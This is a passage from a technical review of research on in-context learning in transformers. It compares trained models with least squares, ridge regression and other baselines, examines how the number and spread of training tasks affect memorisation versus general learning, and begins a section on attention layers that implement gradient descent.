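Garg and colleagues assumed that this hypothetical model had stored all 32 million vectors and could always find the one nearest to the true $w$. Even with these assumptions, its average error in a simulation was 0.216, because 32 million points are thinly spread in 20 dimensions. The trained transformer's error with 40 examples was over 200 times lower.

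They then trained a model on only 10,000 distinct vectors, with fresh inputs in every prompt. The best stored vector would give an error of 0.505, yet the model's error on new functions stayed close to the original model's. This test is more convincing because memorisation was feasible. The 10,000 vectors contain 200,000 numbers, which a network with 9.5 million parameters might well store, whereas the 32 million vectors used to train the original model contain 640 million.

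A model that blended memorised vectors instead of picking one would already have a procedure for learning new functions. Any $w$ is a combination of 20 linearly independent stored vectors, but finding the right combination means solving 20 equations in 20 unknowns, which is the original regression problem. The argument therefore rules out mere selection from a list, at least with 10,000 or more training functions. Other experiments have used far fewer.

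### Prompts unlike those in training

Success on new functions from the training distribution is the second of the three kinds of generalisation distinguished earlier. Garg and colleagues tested the third by changing the prompts given to the same trained model. Least squares has an error of 0 in every row of this table.

| Change at test time | Transformer's error with 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
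| All inputs lie in a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.00057 |
| Example inputs share one pattern of signs, the query doesn't | 0.004 |
| Coefficients tripled | 0.0278 |
| Inputs doubled | 0.043 |
| Inputs cut to a third | 0.30 |
| Inputs tripled | 0.58 |

In the third row, each coordinate has the same sign in all the examples, so the examples all lie in the same orthant, one of about a million such regions, and the query almost always lies in another. The model's error was about seven times its normal level, though still very small, while Garg and colleagues describe the model as unaffected by this mismatch. A method that copied labels from nearby inputs would have done far worse.

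The model clearly failed in the last row. Tripling the inputs has the same effect on the labels as tripling the coefficients, but the error was about 20 times larger when the inputs were tripled, so large labels alone can't explain the failure. The model had learned to process only inputs of a certain size, a restriction that least squares doesn't have.

The transformer also did worse on inputs that varied far more in some directions than in others. The variance in the $i$-th direction was proportional to $1/i^2$, so the last direction had 1/400 of the variance of the first. The transformer matched least squares for the first 10 examples, but then its error stopped falling. Least squares still recovers $w$ exactly from 20 such examples, because even small variation in the inputs is enough to determine $w$ when the labels have no noise.

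With noisy labels, the model tracked least squares except when the number of examples was close to 20. Its error still peaked near that number, as the error of least squares does, because the least squares fit there passes through every noisy label. Ridge regression would have been better, but the model was trained only on noiseless labels, so training did not reward handling noise.

### Sparse functions, decision trees and small networks

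Garg and colleagues trained separate transformers on harder classes. In one class, only 3 of the 20 coefficients were non-zero. Someone who knows this can use Lasso, a variant of least squares that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and so pushes many of them to zero. With 10 examples, the transformer had an error of 0.09 and Lasso 0.08, while least squares would have an error of about 0.5. The transformer was given no explicit information about sparsity, so it must have learned to use it from the training tasks.

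Another class contained decision trees of depth 4. Each tree asks four yes-or-no questions of the form "is this coordinate positive?" and outputs the value attached to the leaf it reaches. The competition was greedy tree learning, which builds one tree a question at a time, and XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up many small trees. With 100 examples, the errors were:

| Method | Given the inputs | Given only the signs of the inputs |
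|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree learning | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | 0.12 | not tested |

Garg and colleagues searched over XGBoost's number of trees, their depth and the learning rate, so poor tuning doesn't explain the gap between 0.12 and 0.62. The transformer had trained on millions of trees from the same distribution as the test trees, so its parameters could encode that every split compares a coordinate with zero, every tree has depth 4, and leaf values follow a normal distribution. XGBoost had only the 100 examples and a general bias toward trees.

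The right-hand column shows how much such knowledge helps. Giving XGBoost only the signs in effect builds in the fact that all thresholds are at zero, and this closes more than half of the gap. The comparison is therefore not evidence that a transformer learns trees better in general. On a table of real data, with thresholds anywhere and trees of any depth, the transformer would lose its advantage and might do worse than XGBoost. Garg and colleagues tested this model only on trees from the training distribution.

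The third class, small neural networks with 100 hidden units, allows the most direct comparison with single-target learning. The baseline was a new network of the same shape, fitted to the prompt's examples in 5,000 steps of gradient descent. The transformer processed the same examples in one forward pass. With 100 examples, both had an error of 0.17.

The same transformer also had modest success learning linear functions, which it had not trained on. With 100 examples of a linear function, its error was 0.01, compared with 0.003 for the fitted network and 0 for least squares. Linear functions belong to the training class, because two hidden units can represent one exactly, but random networks with 100 units are almost never linear, so the task was out-of-distribution.

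### Boolean functions

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, found much worse failures on problems that look easier. They trained transformers and other sequence models on functions that take a string of bits and return 0 or 1. They also fitted a separate ordinary feed-forward network to each target function, using as many examples as the prompt held. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the last input of the prompt.

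| Function class | Input bits | Constant answer | Network fitted to one function | LSTM, in context | Transformer, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction: certain bits all have required values | 28 | 69.9 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3-DNF: at least one of three conjunctions holds | 28 | 55.6 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 95.2 |
| Majority vote of a hidden subset of bits | 28 | 55.5 | 84.0 | 91.2 | 91.5 |
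| Threshold: a weighted sum of bits passes a cutoff | 28 | 50.5 | 89.6 | 83.9 | 85.3 |
| Parity of 2 hidden bits | 10 | 50.6 | 100.0 | 51.1 | 53.7 |
| Parity of a hidden subset of bits | 20 | 49.2 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 |

On conjunctions, the transformer needed about as few examples as the best known algorithms. It beat the network fitted to one function, presumably because its training tasks had biased it toward conjunctions. On threshold functions, the network fitted to one function did better, so training on many tasks doesn't guarantee an advantage even when the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

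Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers did no better than guessing on parity functions, even with 139 examples. A parity function returns 1 when an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset of its input are 1. The failure is surprising because parity functions are linear in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a little over 20 examples usually determine a parity function of 20 bits. Garg and colleagues' transformer learned ordinary linear functions from about that many examples.

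The two-bit version has only 45 possible functions on 10 bits, so a model could succeed by storing all 45 and discarding those that contradict the examples. The transformer did not learn even this form of task identification.

The examples contained enough information and the task was simple, so the problem lay in training. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the gradients fell almost to zero after a few steps, though they couldn't say exactly why. They also measured how strongly pairs of functions in each class are correlated on random inputs. Models did best on the classes with high correlation, and two different parity functions have zero correlation. This suggests that gradient descent fails on parity functions because partial progress doesn't reduce the loss. A parity function that is wrong about one bit is right only half the time, whereas a roughly correct linear function gives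 roughly correct answers.

Bhattamishra and colleagues removed this difficulty by starting each prompt with a teaching sequence, a short list of examples that fits only one function in the class. Transformers trained on such prompts reached perfect accuracy on all five classes tested this way, including parities of a few bits. However, the procedure they acquired depended on the prompt format. A model trained on conjunctions with teaching sequences did poorly without them, while one trained on both kinds of prompt did well on both.

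### Larger values, longer prompts and other architectures

Later experiments mostly confirm that transformers can learn simple functions in context, but they narrow the claim that transformers perform comparably to least squares. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained over 30 models on lines $y = ax + b$ and tested them on much steeper ones. When $a$ and $b$ were spread 3 times as widely in testing as in training, a 12-layer model had a squared error of 0.3, which is 1.6% of the error from always answering 0. When they were spread 10 times as widely, its error was 73.5, or 37% of the error from always answering 0. Averaging the labels of the three nearest inputs gave an error of 4.0 on the widest spread, although it was less accurate than the transformer on ordinary lines.

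These figures agree with those of Garg and colleagues, who also found small errors but tested coefficients only up to 3 times the training size. They also show how soon accuracy is lost with larger coefficients. Naim and colleagues traced the failure to limits on the model's output. They trained one model with $a$, $b$ and the inputs all between −5 and 5, so every label lay between −30 and 30. Tested on $y = 9x$, the model was roughly right while the true value stayed in that range, but beyond it the predictions levelled off near the limit. Training on a wider range moved the limits outward but made the model less accurate on small values.

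Naim and colleagues conclude that their models do not perform linear regression. This is right for large values, where least squares would have made no errors, but less certain for ordinary values. No training line had a slope of 9, yet the model followed such a line up to the limit, as we would expect if it approximated least squares only over a bounded range.

In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) asked how efficiently a transformer uses additional examples. Their functions are sums of waves with an unknown number of frequencies, plus noise, and the Bayes-optimal prediction can be calculated exactly. For each target error, they divided the number of examples the transformer needed by the number the Bayes-optimal predictor needed. The ratio was at most 1.1 for lenient targets, which took about 19 examples on average, and about 1.45 for the strictest.

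The cause was a Bayes gap that stopped shrinking after a few examples. Suppose the posterior variance after $k$ examples is $1/k$ and the gap stays at 0.002. To bring the error down to 0.1, the Bayes-optimal predictor needs 10 examples and the transformer needs 11. For an error of 0.01 they need 100 and 125, and for 0.004 they need 250 and 500. The transformer's error never falls below 0.002, however long the prompt is. The gap is a small part of its error in short prompts but becomes the main source as prompts get longer.

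The gap grew sharply when prompts were more than twice as long as those in training, but the inefficiency had already appeared at lengths used in training. Larger models and longer training prompts reduced the gap without changing this pattern. Joo and Klabjan call the inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning, but their theorem proves less than that. It assumes that the gap never falls below some positive value and derives the growing inefficiency from that assumption. Their experiments support the assumption for the transformers they trained, but the theorem would not apply to a model whose gap kept shrinking toward zero.

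Attention helps with some function classes but is not necessary for in-context learning, as Hochreiter and colleagues' recurrent network had already suggested. The LSTM in the table above, a recurrent network without attention, nearly matched the transformer on most Boolean classes, though Bhattamishra and colleagues found that it did worse on linear regression.

*Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) revises the result on parity. It reports that Mamba, a newer network that carries information forward in a fixed-size state, can learn parities of a few bits in context. A hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers learned them about as quickly, and it matched transformers at retrieving stored items from the prompt, where Mamba alone was weaker. The hybrid needed a Mamba layer first to learn parities efficiently. The failure on parity therefore depends on the architecture and how it trains, and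 is not a limit of in-context learning itself.

Later papers on the same setting include *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) and, for classification by transformers, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026).

### From constructed prompts to ordinary text

These experiments establish that a standard transformer, trained by standard methods, can acquire a procedure for learning functions that were not in its training data. For linear functions, the run with 10,000 coefficient vectors is very strong evidence against the previously reasonable suspicion that a network with fixed parameters only looks up tasks from training.

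Garg and colleagues say explicitly that their results leave open whether language models acquire such a procedure from text. A model that ignored the examples in their training prompts could make no progress. Ordinary text creates much less need to use examples, because a language model can lower its loss by learning grammar, facts and common phrases, and many tasks recur often enough for the model to store them.

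Garg and colleagues suggest that models trained explicitly on such prompts might indicate an upper bound on what a model like GPT-3 can do in context. That seems plausible for networks of equal size and similar design, but GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and their model has only 9.5 million. To measure what a language model can do in context, researchers have to test that model directly, on functions it could not have memorized from its training text.

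## Experiments that change the number and variety of training tasks

Garg and colleagues' transformer still learned new linear functions after training on only 10,000 coefficient vectors, whereas a model trained on a single vector could store it. Several groups have varied the list of training tasks, and little else, to find the point between these extremes where a model acquires a procedure for learning new functions. A model with a finite list of training tasks can always lower its loss by learning the list, so it isn't obvious why training ever produces anything more general. The experiments also bear on this question.

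### Two predictors for one list of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied linear functions $y = w^\top x$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on the labels. Before training, they drew a fixed set of $M$ coefficient vectors from a standard normal distribution. Every training prompt used one of these vectors, chosen at random, with fresh inputs and noise. Any other vector never appears in training, so it is strictly an out-of-distribution task, even if it is drawn from the same normal distribution.

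The best predictor is the posterior mean, but there are now two reasonable priors. If the prior is the list itself, the estimate of the coefficients is an average over the list,

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where the $p_i$ sum to one and the vectors that fit the examples best get the most weight. We can call this the memorising predictor. If the prior is the whole bell curve, the posterior mean is ridge regression,

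$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs. This formula contains no list.

Suppose there is one coefficient, the noise variance is 0.25, and the training slopes are 1 and 3. The table gives each predictor's estimate of the slope when every example has the input 1.

| Prompt | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
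| No examples | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| True slope 5, one example (1, 5) | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| True slope 5, ten such examples | 3.00 | 4.88 |
| True slope 3, one example (1, 3) | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| True slope 3, ten such examples | 3.00 | 2.93 |

When the true slope is 5, a single example favours slope 3 over slope 1 by $e^{24}$ to 1, or about 26 billion to 1. More examples only raise that ratio, so the memorising predictor's estimate never exceeds 3, while ridge regression's approaches 5. The last two rows show that this flexibility makes ridge regression less accurate on a slope from the training list. After one example, it is still off by 0.6, while the memorising predictor is almost exact. No predictor has a lower average loss on the training tasks than the memorising one, so a model that fully minimised its training loss would behave like it.

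### A threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks

For most of their experiments, Raventós and colleagues used 8 coefficients, up to 16 examples per prompt, and a noise variance of 0.25. They trained an eight-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture for 500,000 steps of 256 prompts each, or 128 million prompts in total, regardless of the length of the list of training tasks. They then compared its predictions with those of both formulas, on the training tasks and on new ones.

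With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched the memorising predictor's. The transformer did about as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved toward those of ridge regression, and it did far better than the memorising predictor on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues also tested coefficient vectors midway between two training vectors. On these, the transformer beat the memorising predictor but not ridge regression when trained on 1,024 tasks, and did as well as ridge regression when trained on 32,768.

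Raventós and colleagues then gave the model more prompts from the same list of tasks, first by doubling and quadrupling the number of prompts per step, and separately by doubling the number of steps. With up to $2^{14}$ = 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the transformer toward the memorising predictor, as expected if more prompts per task help a model learn its list. With $2^{15}$ = 32,768 tasks or more, it moved the transformer toward ridge regression. They call the point where the effect reverses the "task diversity threshold", where diversity means the number of training tasks.

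The threshold is therefore the number of training tasks above which further training stops hurting performance on new tasks, but a model can succeed on new tasks with fewer. Such a model can still be close to the general solution when training stops, which probably explains why Garg and colleagues' model did well with only 10,000 vectors. We should expect a model below the threshold to move away from that solution if training goes on long enough.

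Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer was only running a blurred version of the memorising predictor because it couldn't store thousands of vectors precisely. They replaced each of the predictor's stored vectors with a small Gaussian cloud, whose width they tuned for the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor.

The threshold rose slowly with the number of coefficients, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks for 8 coefficients to $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32. This is strong evidence against any explanation in which the list of training tasks simply covers the space of tasks, because the number of vectors needed to cover it grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

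The threshold also depended on model size. It was near 2,900 tasks for a smaller, four-layer transformer and about 23,000 for the larger one. Making the small model deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the larger model had no effect. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate. These results make sense if a model with more capacity can learn a longer list of tasks before the general solution becomes easier to learn.

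### From scrambled digits to unseen datasets

Kirsch and colleagues found a similar progression in image classification, where no formula gives the best predictor. They made tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by multiplying every image by a random matrix and shuffling the ten labels. In one task, a scrambled 7 might carry the label 2. Each new matrix and shuffle makes a new task, so they could produce as many as they liked.

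The first model was an ordinary feed-forward classifier trained on many tasks at once. It received a single scrambled image and no labelled examples, so it had to rely on in-weights learning. The number of tasks it could fit grew only in proportion to its size. A transformer that received a sequence of labelled images could fit what looked like an unlimited number of tasks, including new ones, once the model and the number of training tasks were both large enough.

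Kirsch and colleagues measured how much the transformer's accuracy rose between the first and last image of a sequence, to see what it had learned. With few training tasks, accuracy didn't rise at all, because the model had memorised them. With more tasks, it rose only on the training tasks, which is task identification. With at least $2^{13}$ = 8,192 tasks, it also rose on new tasks and on images of clothing. This threshold isn't directly comparable with the one in regression, because it marks the first success on new tasks, while the regression threshold marks a change in the effect of more data.

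The next table shows the percentage of correct answers after 99 labelled examples for a transformer trained only on scrambled MNIST digits. Guessing gives about 10%. The transformer is compared with a network that takes one gradient descent step after each of the same examples.

| Dataset | Transformer, in context | Network trained on the examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, newly scrambled | 73.7 | 70.3 |
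| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2 | 50.8 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4 | 37.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 19.4 | 14.8 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 14.6 | 10.2 |

The clothing and the Japanese characters are much further from the training data than a new coefficient vector is in regression, so this is good evidence for a fairly general procedure. The photographs show its limits. Random scrambling destroys the spatial layout of an image, so a procedure that works on any scrambling can't use the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues passed the images through a network trained on a large photo collection and then scrambled its output. The network trained on the examples is also a fairly weak baseline, because it got only one update per example.

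More tasks did not always help within a fixed amount of training. The loss often stayed almost flat for tens of thousands of steps before it dropped. This plateau was longer when there were more tasks in total and shorter when each batch contained more of them. With many tasks and small batches, the model was still on the plateau when training ended after 50,000 steps. A fixed label order for part of every batch removed the plateau, even though it made that part of the data easy to memorise. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that natural data, including language, contain easy parts that help in the same way.

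Across architectures, the amount of memory a network had for its prompt predicted its success better than its number of weights did. An LSTM, a recurrent network that must compress the whole prompt into a fixed-size state, reached only 25.4% accuracy on newly scrambled digits.

### Why a higher training loss can be better

In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, the transformers that matched ridge regression on new tasks had a higher training loss than the memorising predictor. This excess loss is the Bayes gap from the earlier split of the error, measured on the training distribution, and the transformers' success on new tasks depended on it. If training had closed the gap, the model's estimate would have stayed at 3 when the true slope was 5. The word "non-Bayesian" in their title refers to this departure from the best predictor for the training list. They suggest that something in the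 training process acts as an implicit constraint that keeps the transformer from learning the list, but they don't identify it.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that the behaviour is Bayesian after all, if we include a preference for simpler solutions. They treat training as a gradual weighing of two hypotheses, the memorising predictor and the general one, and model the network's output as an average of the two. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

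$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) \;-\; \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

The first term is the evidence from the data, which grows more slowly than the number of steps. In this term, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is. The second term is a penalty for complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each complexity $K$ as the compressed size of the predictor's code and data. A list of 32,768 vectors with 8 coefficients each contains 262,144 numbers, while the ridge formula needs no list, so the penalty on memorising grows with the number of tasks.

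Early in training, the penalty outweighs the evidence and the network behaves like the general predictor. The evidence keeps growing while the penalty stays fixed, so the network eventually switches to behaving like the memorising predictor. The switch takes disproportionately longer for longer lists, which have a larger penalty. If $1-\alpha$ were one half, for instance, doubling the penalty would quadruple the number of steps. The loss difference between the predictors is also smaller on a long list, which delays the switch further.

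In each of three settings (linear regression, classification, and estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn), Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only the three numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ across 11 training runs. In linear regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformer's predictions on average, and the results in the other settings were about as good. Wider networks memorised more, and the formula captured this with a smaller fitted complexity penalty.

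The formula fits closely, but it assumes the preference for simplicity rather than explaining it. Wurgaft and colleagues call its assumed link between compressed size and difficulty for a transformer a crucial limitation. They also chose settings where two known predictors explain nearly all of the model's behaviour, and they tested the predictions on sequences from the training tasks, leaving new tasks for later work. Their main argument against the "non-Bayesian" label seems right, though it is partly a matter of definition. The general predictor is best when tasks are drawn from the bell curve, and the memorising predictor when they are drawn from the list, so we have to say which prior we mean before calling either behaviour Bayesian.

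Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a possible source for the preference. They studied kernel regression, a method that combines a fixed set of functions of the prompt and can't develop new internal features. On the task of Raventós and colleagues, it learns the memorising predictor piece by piece as the amount of training data grows, starting with the simplest polynomials:

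1. It learns to apply the average of the training vectors to the query, whatever the examples are.
2. It learns terms that multiply a label, the input that goes with it, and the query. The sum of labels times inputs points roughly along the true coefficients for any linear function, so the model can now handle new tasks.
3. It learns terms of higher degree, which depend on finer details of the training list and pull the estimate toward the nearest stored vector.

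On this account, the general solution is an underfitted version of the memorising one. Training passes through it on the way to the memorising solution, which has a lower training loss. The general solution only approximates ridge regression, though. After the second step, the model recovers a fraction of about $L/(L+d+1)$ of the true coefficients, where $L$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of coefficients. That is 64% for 16 examples and 8 coefficients, and 96% for 96 examples and 3 coefficients.

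The account also predicts that the number of tasks matters only indirectly. A longer random list of tasks matches the bell curve it was drawn from more closely, so it has fewer peculiarities to memorise. Turnbull and Simon tested this with lists they built by hand. A network with fixed random features learned new functions of three variables almost perfectly from just four training tasks, because the tasks' vectors averaged to zero and were spread equally in all directions. The network still hadn't memorised the four tasks after a billion training prompts.

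They ran a similar test on 12-layer transformers with 256 training tasks, using 8 coefficients and 16 examples. All the lists had a mean of zero and equal spread in every direction, but they differed in kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a bell curve's. With an ordinary random list, the transformer came close to ridge regression and then began to memorise. When they reduced the list's excess kurtosis to 30% of its original value, memorising began later. When they removed it entirely, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression for the whole run, although 256 tasks is far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found.

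This experiment directly tests the theory in a model that develops its own features, which makes it more convincing than the kernel calculations alone. Turnbull and Simon conclude that what matters is how Gaussian the training tasks are. I would be careful about taking this literally, because Raventós and colleagues also drew coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and with enough tasks their transformer matched the best predictor for that distribution. The harmful details are presumably those specific to the particular list of training tasks, not those of the population it was drawn from. Turnbull and Simon's theory covers only linear functions with Gaussian inputs, where these two kinds of detail are easy to distinguish.

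### Spreading the tasks out

A large number of training tasks can still cover a narrow range. If every training slope lies between 2.9 and 3.1, even a million of them give a model little reason to learn a procedure that works at −2. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) tested the spread of tasks separately from their number, again with linear functions. According to *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the training vectors came from only part of the surface of a sphere, and the size of that part was the measure of diversity. When the part was small, transformers learned in context only for tasks from the same region, but once it was large enough, they switched to a solution that worked over the whole sphere. The experiments showed similar transitions for non-linear functions.

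Kwon and colleagues prove, for one case, exactly which new tasks a trained layer of linear attention will handle. Suppose there are four coefficients, and half the training tasks use only the first and second, while the other half use only the first and third. No training task uses the second and third together, but the layer handles such a task because it combines directions that do appear in training. The layer fails on a task that uses the fourth coefficient, which no training task uses, and its error depends on the angle between the new task and the training directions.

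Like Magen and Vardi's model, such a layer learns a single matrix that filters directions, so it can't represent the fact that the second and third coefficients never occurred together. Success on a combination absent from training can therefore look like out-of-distribution generalisation when the model has only learned which directions matter. Kwon and colleagues report experiments that extend the result to ordinary transformers and non-linear functions, but the proof doesn't cover ordinary transformers, because they could in principle learn which combinations occur. Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention can't express the memorising predictor, so it also can't show the competition between the two solutions.

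Variety can also speed up training, whereas Kirsch and colleagues saw longer plateaus. Kwon and colleagues reproduced a finding by Kim and colleagues that a transformer trained on a mixture of function classes leaves the plateau sooner than one trained on a single class. During the plateau, Kwon and colleagues' own model learns the directions that the groups of tasks share, and it then learns the remaining ones quickly. Most of the apparent conflict comes from two different meanings of diversity. Kirsch and colleagues added more random scramblings, which made early memorising harder. Kwon and colleagues divided a fixed set of directions into overlapping groups, so every group helped the model learn the shared part.

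### When the weights already hold the answer

Even the memorising predictor needs the examples in its prompt to identify which stored task they come from, whereas in-weights learning doesn't need them. If an input has the same label throughout training, a model can store the pair and answer without using the examples. When the prompt also contains an example with the right label, both methods give the right answer in training. We can only tell which one the model uses by testing it on prompts where the two methods give different answers, such as prompts that pair familiar images with new labels.

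Raventós and colleagues summarize *Data distributional properties drive emergent in-context learning in transformers* (Chan et al., 2022) as finding, in a toy setting, that in-context learning requires data with bursts and rare classes. In a burst, items of one class appear close together, as an unusual surname does in a news story. Bursts would help because the earlier items reveal the label of the next one, and rare classes would help because a class that appears only a few times in training is hardly worth storing. Ordinary text has both properties, which may partly explain why language models learn in context without anyone arranging their data into tasks.

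*The transient nature of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (Singh et al., 2023) found that in-context learning can appear during training and later disappear. According to *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a model that can solve its training problems either from the context or from stored answers usually starts by using the context and gradually switches to stored answers. The training loss can keep falling during the switch, so it can't be used to detect the change. One remedy is to make storing the answers impossible. The main experiments in *Softmax ≥ Linear* did this by giving each of about 410 million prompts its own rule for assigning labels, far more rules than the weights could hold.

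Something similar can happen when people fine-tune a model on prompts that contain examples. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found that a measure of in-context learning fell quickly during such training if the examples in each prompt were chosen at random and so seldom helped with the query. Choosing examples similar to the query made the model rely less on stored answers, but also made it more likely to copy labels from the prompt.

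### Is fading inevitable?

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived how much data each solution needs, in a model of text simple enough to solve. There are $D$ topics, and each is a list of probabilities for the $K$ words of a vocabulary. To write a document, pick a topic at random and draw $T$ words from it independently. A model that has stored the topics can work out which one a document belongs to and predict the next word from that topic's probabilities. This is the specialised predictor. The best predictor for an unknown topic counts words instead. After $t$ words, of which $C_a$ were the word $a$, it gives that word the probability

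$$\frac{C_a + 1}{t + K}.$$

With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that appears 4 times in the first 10 gets a probability of 5/42, or about 0.12. This is in-context learning in the loose sense, since the prompt has no separate inputs and labels, but the competition has the same form as in regression.

A model has to estimate either predictor from $N$ training documents, which adds to its loss. Estimating the topics adds about $D(K-1)/(2NT)$, and estimating a counting rule adds about $K^2/(2NT)$. With $K = 32$ words, $D = 512$ topics and $N = 1{,}000$ documents of $T = 128$ words, the topics add 0.062 and the counting rule adds only 0.004. However, the counting rule has a disadvantage on familiar topics, because it doesn't use what training could reveal about them. As the number of documents grows, both estimation losses shrink toward zero and only that disadvantage remains.

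Specialisation takes over once the number of training words exceeds the number of probabilities to learn, $DK$. Doubling the number of topics doubles the data needed for specialisation but doesn't change when in-context learning starts, so in-context learning comes first when there are many topics. Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on such documents and found both transitions at the predicted scales, without fitting any parameters. The loss on new topics fell at first, then rose steeply as the model specialised. Wurgaft and colleagues' urn problem is mathematically the same model, so some of what their formula had to assume can be derived from the data.

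Cagnetta and Christensen object to calling the later solution "memorising", because the model stores topics rather than documents and so still generalises to new documents on those topics. They conclude that fading is inevitable as the training data grow, unless a limit on the network's size or its training prevents it.

A rough count suggests that the exception for limits applies to Raventós and colleagues' experiments above the threshold, where more data from the same list made the models more general. With 32,768 tasks, the list contains 262,144 coefficients, and 128 million prompts with 16 labels each supply about 7,800 labels per coefficient. In the topic model, specialisation begins at about one word per probability. The transformer therefore had more than enough data to learn its list, and it was probably limited by what it could store or what gradient descent could find in the time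 available.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that there is a real threshold. They found that even with a large number of tasks, transformers kept drifting very slowly toward the memorising predictor, and their formula implies that the crossing can come later than any practical training run would reach. The best evidence for a threshold is the timing of the turn toward memorising. In the small transformer, Raventós and colleagues recorded the step at which the predictions came closest to ridge regression before turning away. Up to 1,024 tasks, this step grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, so four times as many tasks should only about double it. With more tasks, the predictions did not turn away within two million steps, although this rule predicts a much earlier turn. This suggests a change in how training proceeds, but no finite run can distinguish a turn that never comes from one that comes very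 late.

The disagreement matters less when deciding how to train a model. Both groups found that larger networks could memorise longer lists of training functions, at least up to a certain size, and that with a short list, more training makes a model worse at new functions. Anyone who adds weights or training steps without adding tasks may therefore lose the more general ability, and should test for it on new tasks throughout training.

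## Inside trained networks: which learning procedure the weights hold

We can't tell from a falling error curve how a transformer computes its answers when it learns new functions from its prompt. Researchers have studied this by writing down weights by hand, comparing trained networks with textbook algorithms, and tracing or altering the intermediate quantities a network computes.

### Three claims behind one phrase

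The phrase "transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can mean three different things. It can mean that some choice of weights would make a transformer carry out gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, which can be proved by writing down such weights. It can also mean that a trained transformer makes the same predictions as gradient descent. Testing this requires comparing the two on many prompts, including some where other algorithms would make different predictions. Finally, it can mean that a trained transformer arrives at its predictions by gradient descent. To show this, researchers must either match the trained weights with a known construction, or find the algorithm's intermediate quantities inside the network and show that changing them changes the output as the algorithm implies.

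Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next. Someone can write down weights that implement a learning procedure, but training may never find them. Different computations can also produce identical predictions. For example, gradient descent that starts at zero and runs long enough reaches the same coefficients as the exact least-squares formula.

### One gradient step as one layer of attention

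A construction by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, needs only a single attention layer. Take a linear model $w^\top x$ and half its mean squared error on the $N$ examples in the prompt:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w^\top x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step of size $\eta$ therefore gives the coefficients $w_1$ and this prediction for the query:

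$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad w_1^\top x_{\text{query}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\,y_i\Big)\big(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}\big).$$

Attention without the softmax multiplies each content vector by its raw score and adds up the results, $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q)$. If the request $q$ is the query input, the address $k_i$ is the example input $x_i$, and the content $v_i$ is the label times $\eta/N$, then the two sums are identical. The weight matrices only have to pick out the input part or the label part of each example's vector and rescale it. The query's label slot holds 0, so the query adds nothing to the sum.

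Suppose the prompt contains (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and the step size is 0.4. The average of label times input is (2 + 8)/2 = 5, so the slope after one step is 2 and the prediction is 6. The attention layer produces the same prediction without computing the slope. Its scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, its contents are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and its output is 0.4 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.

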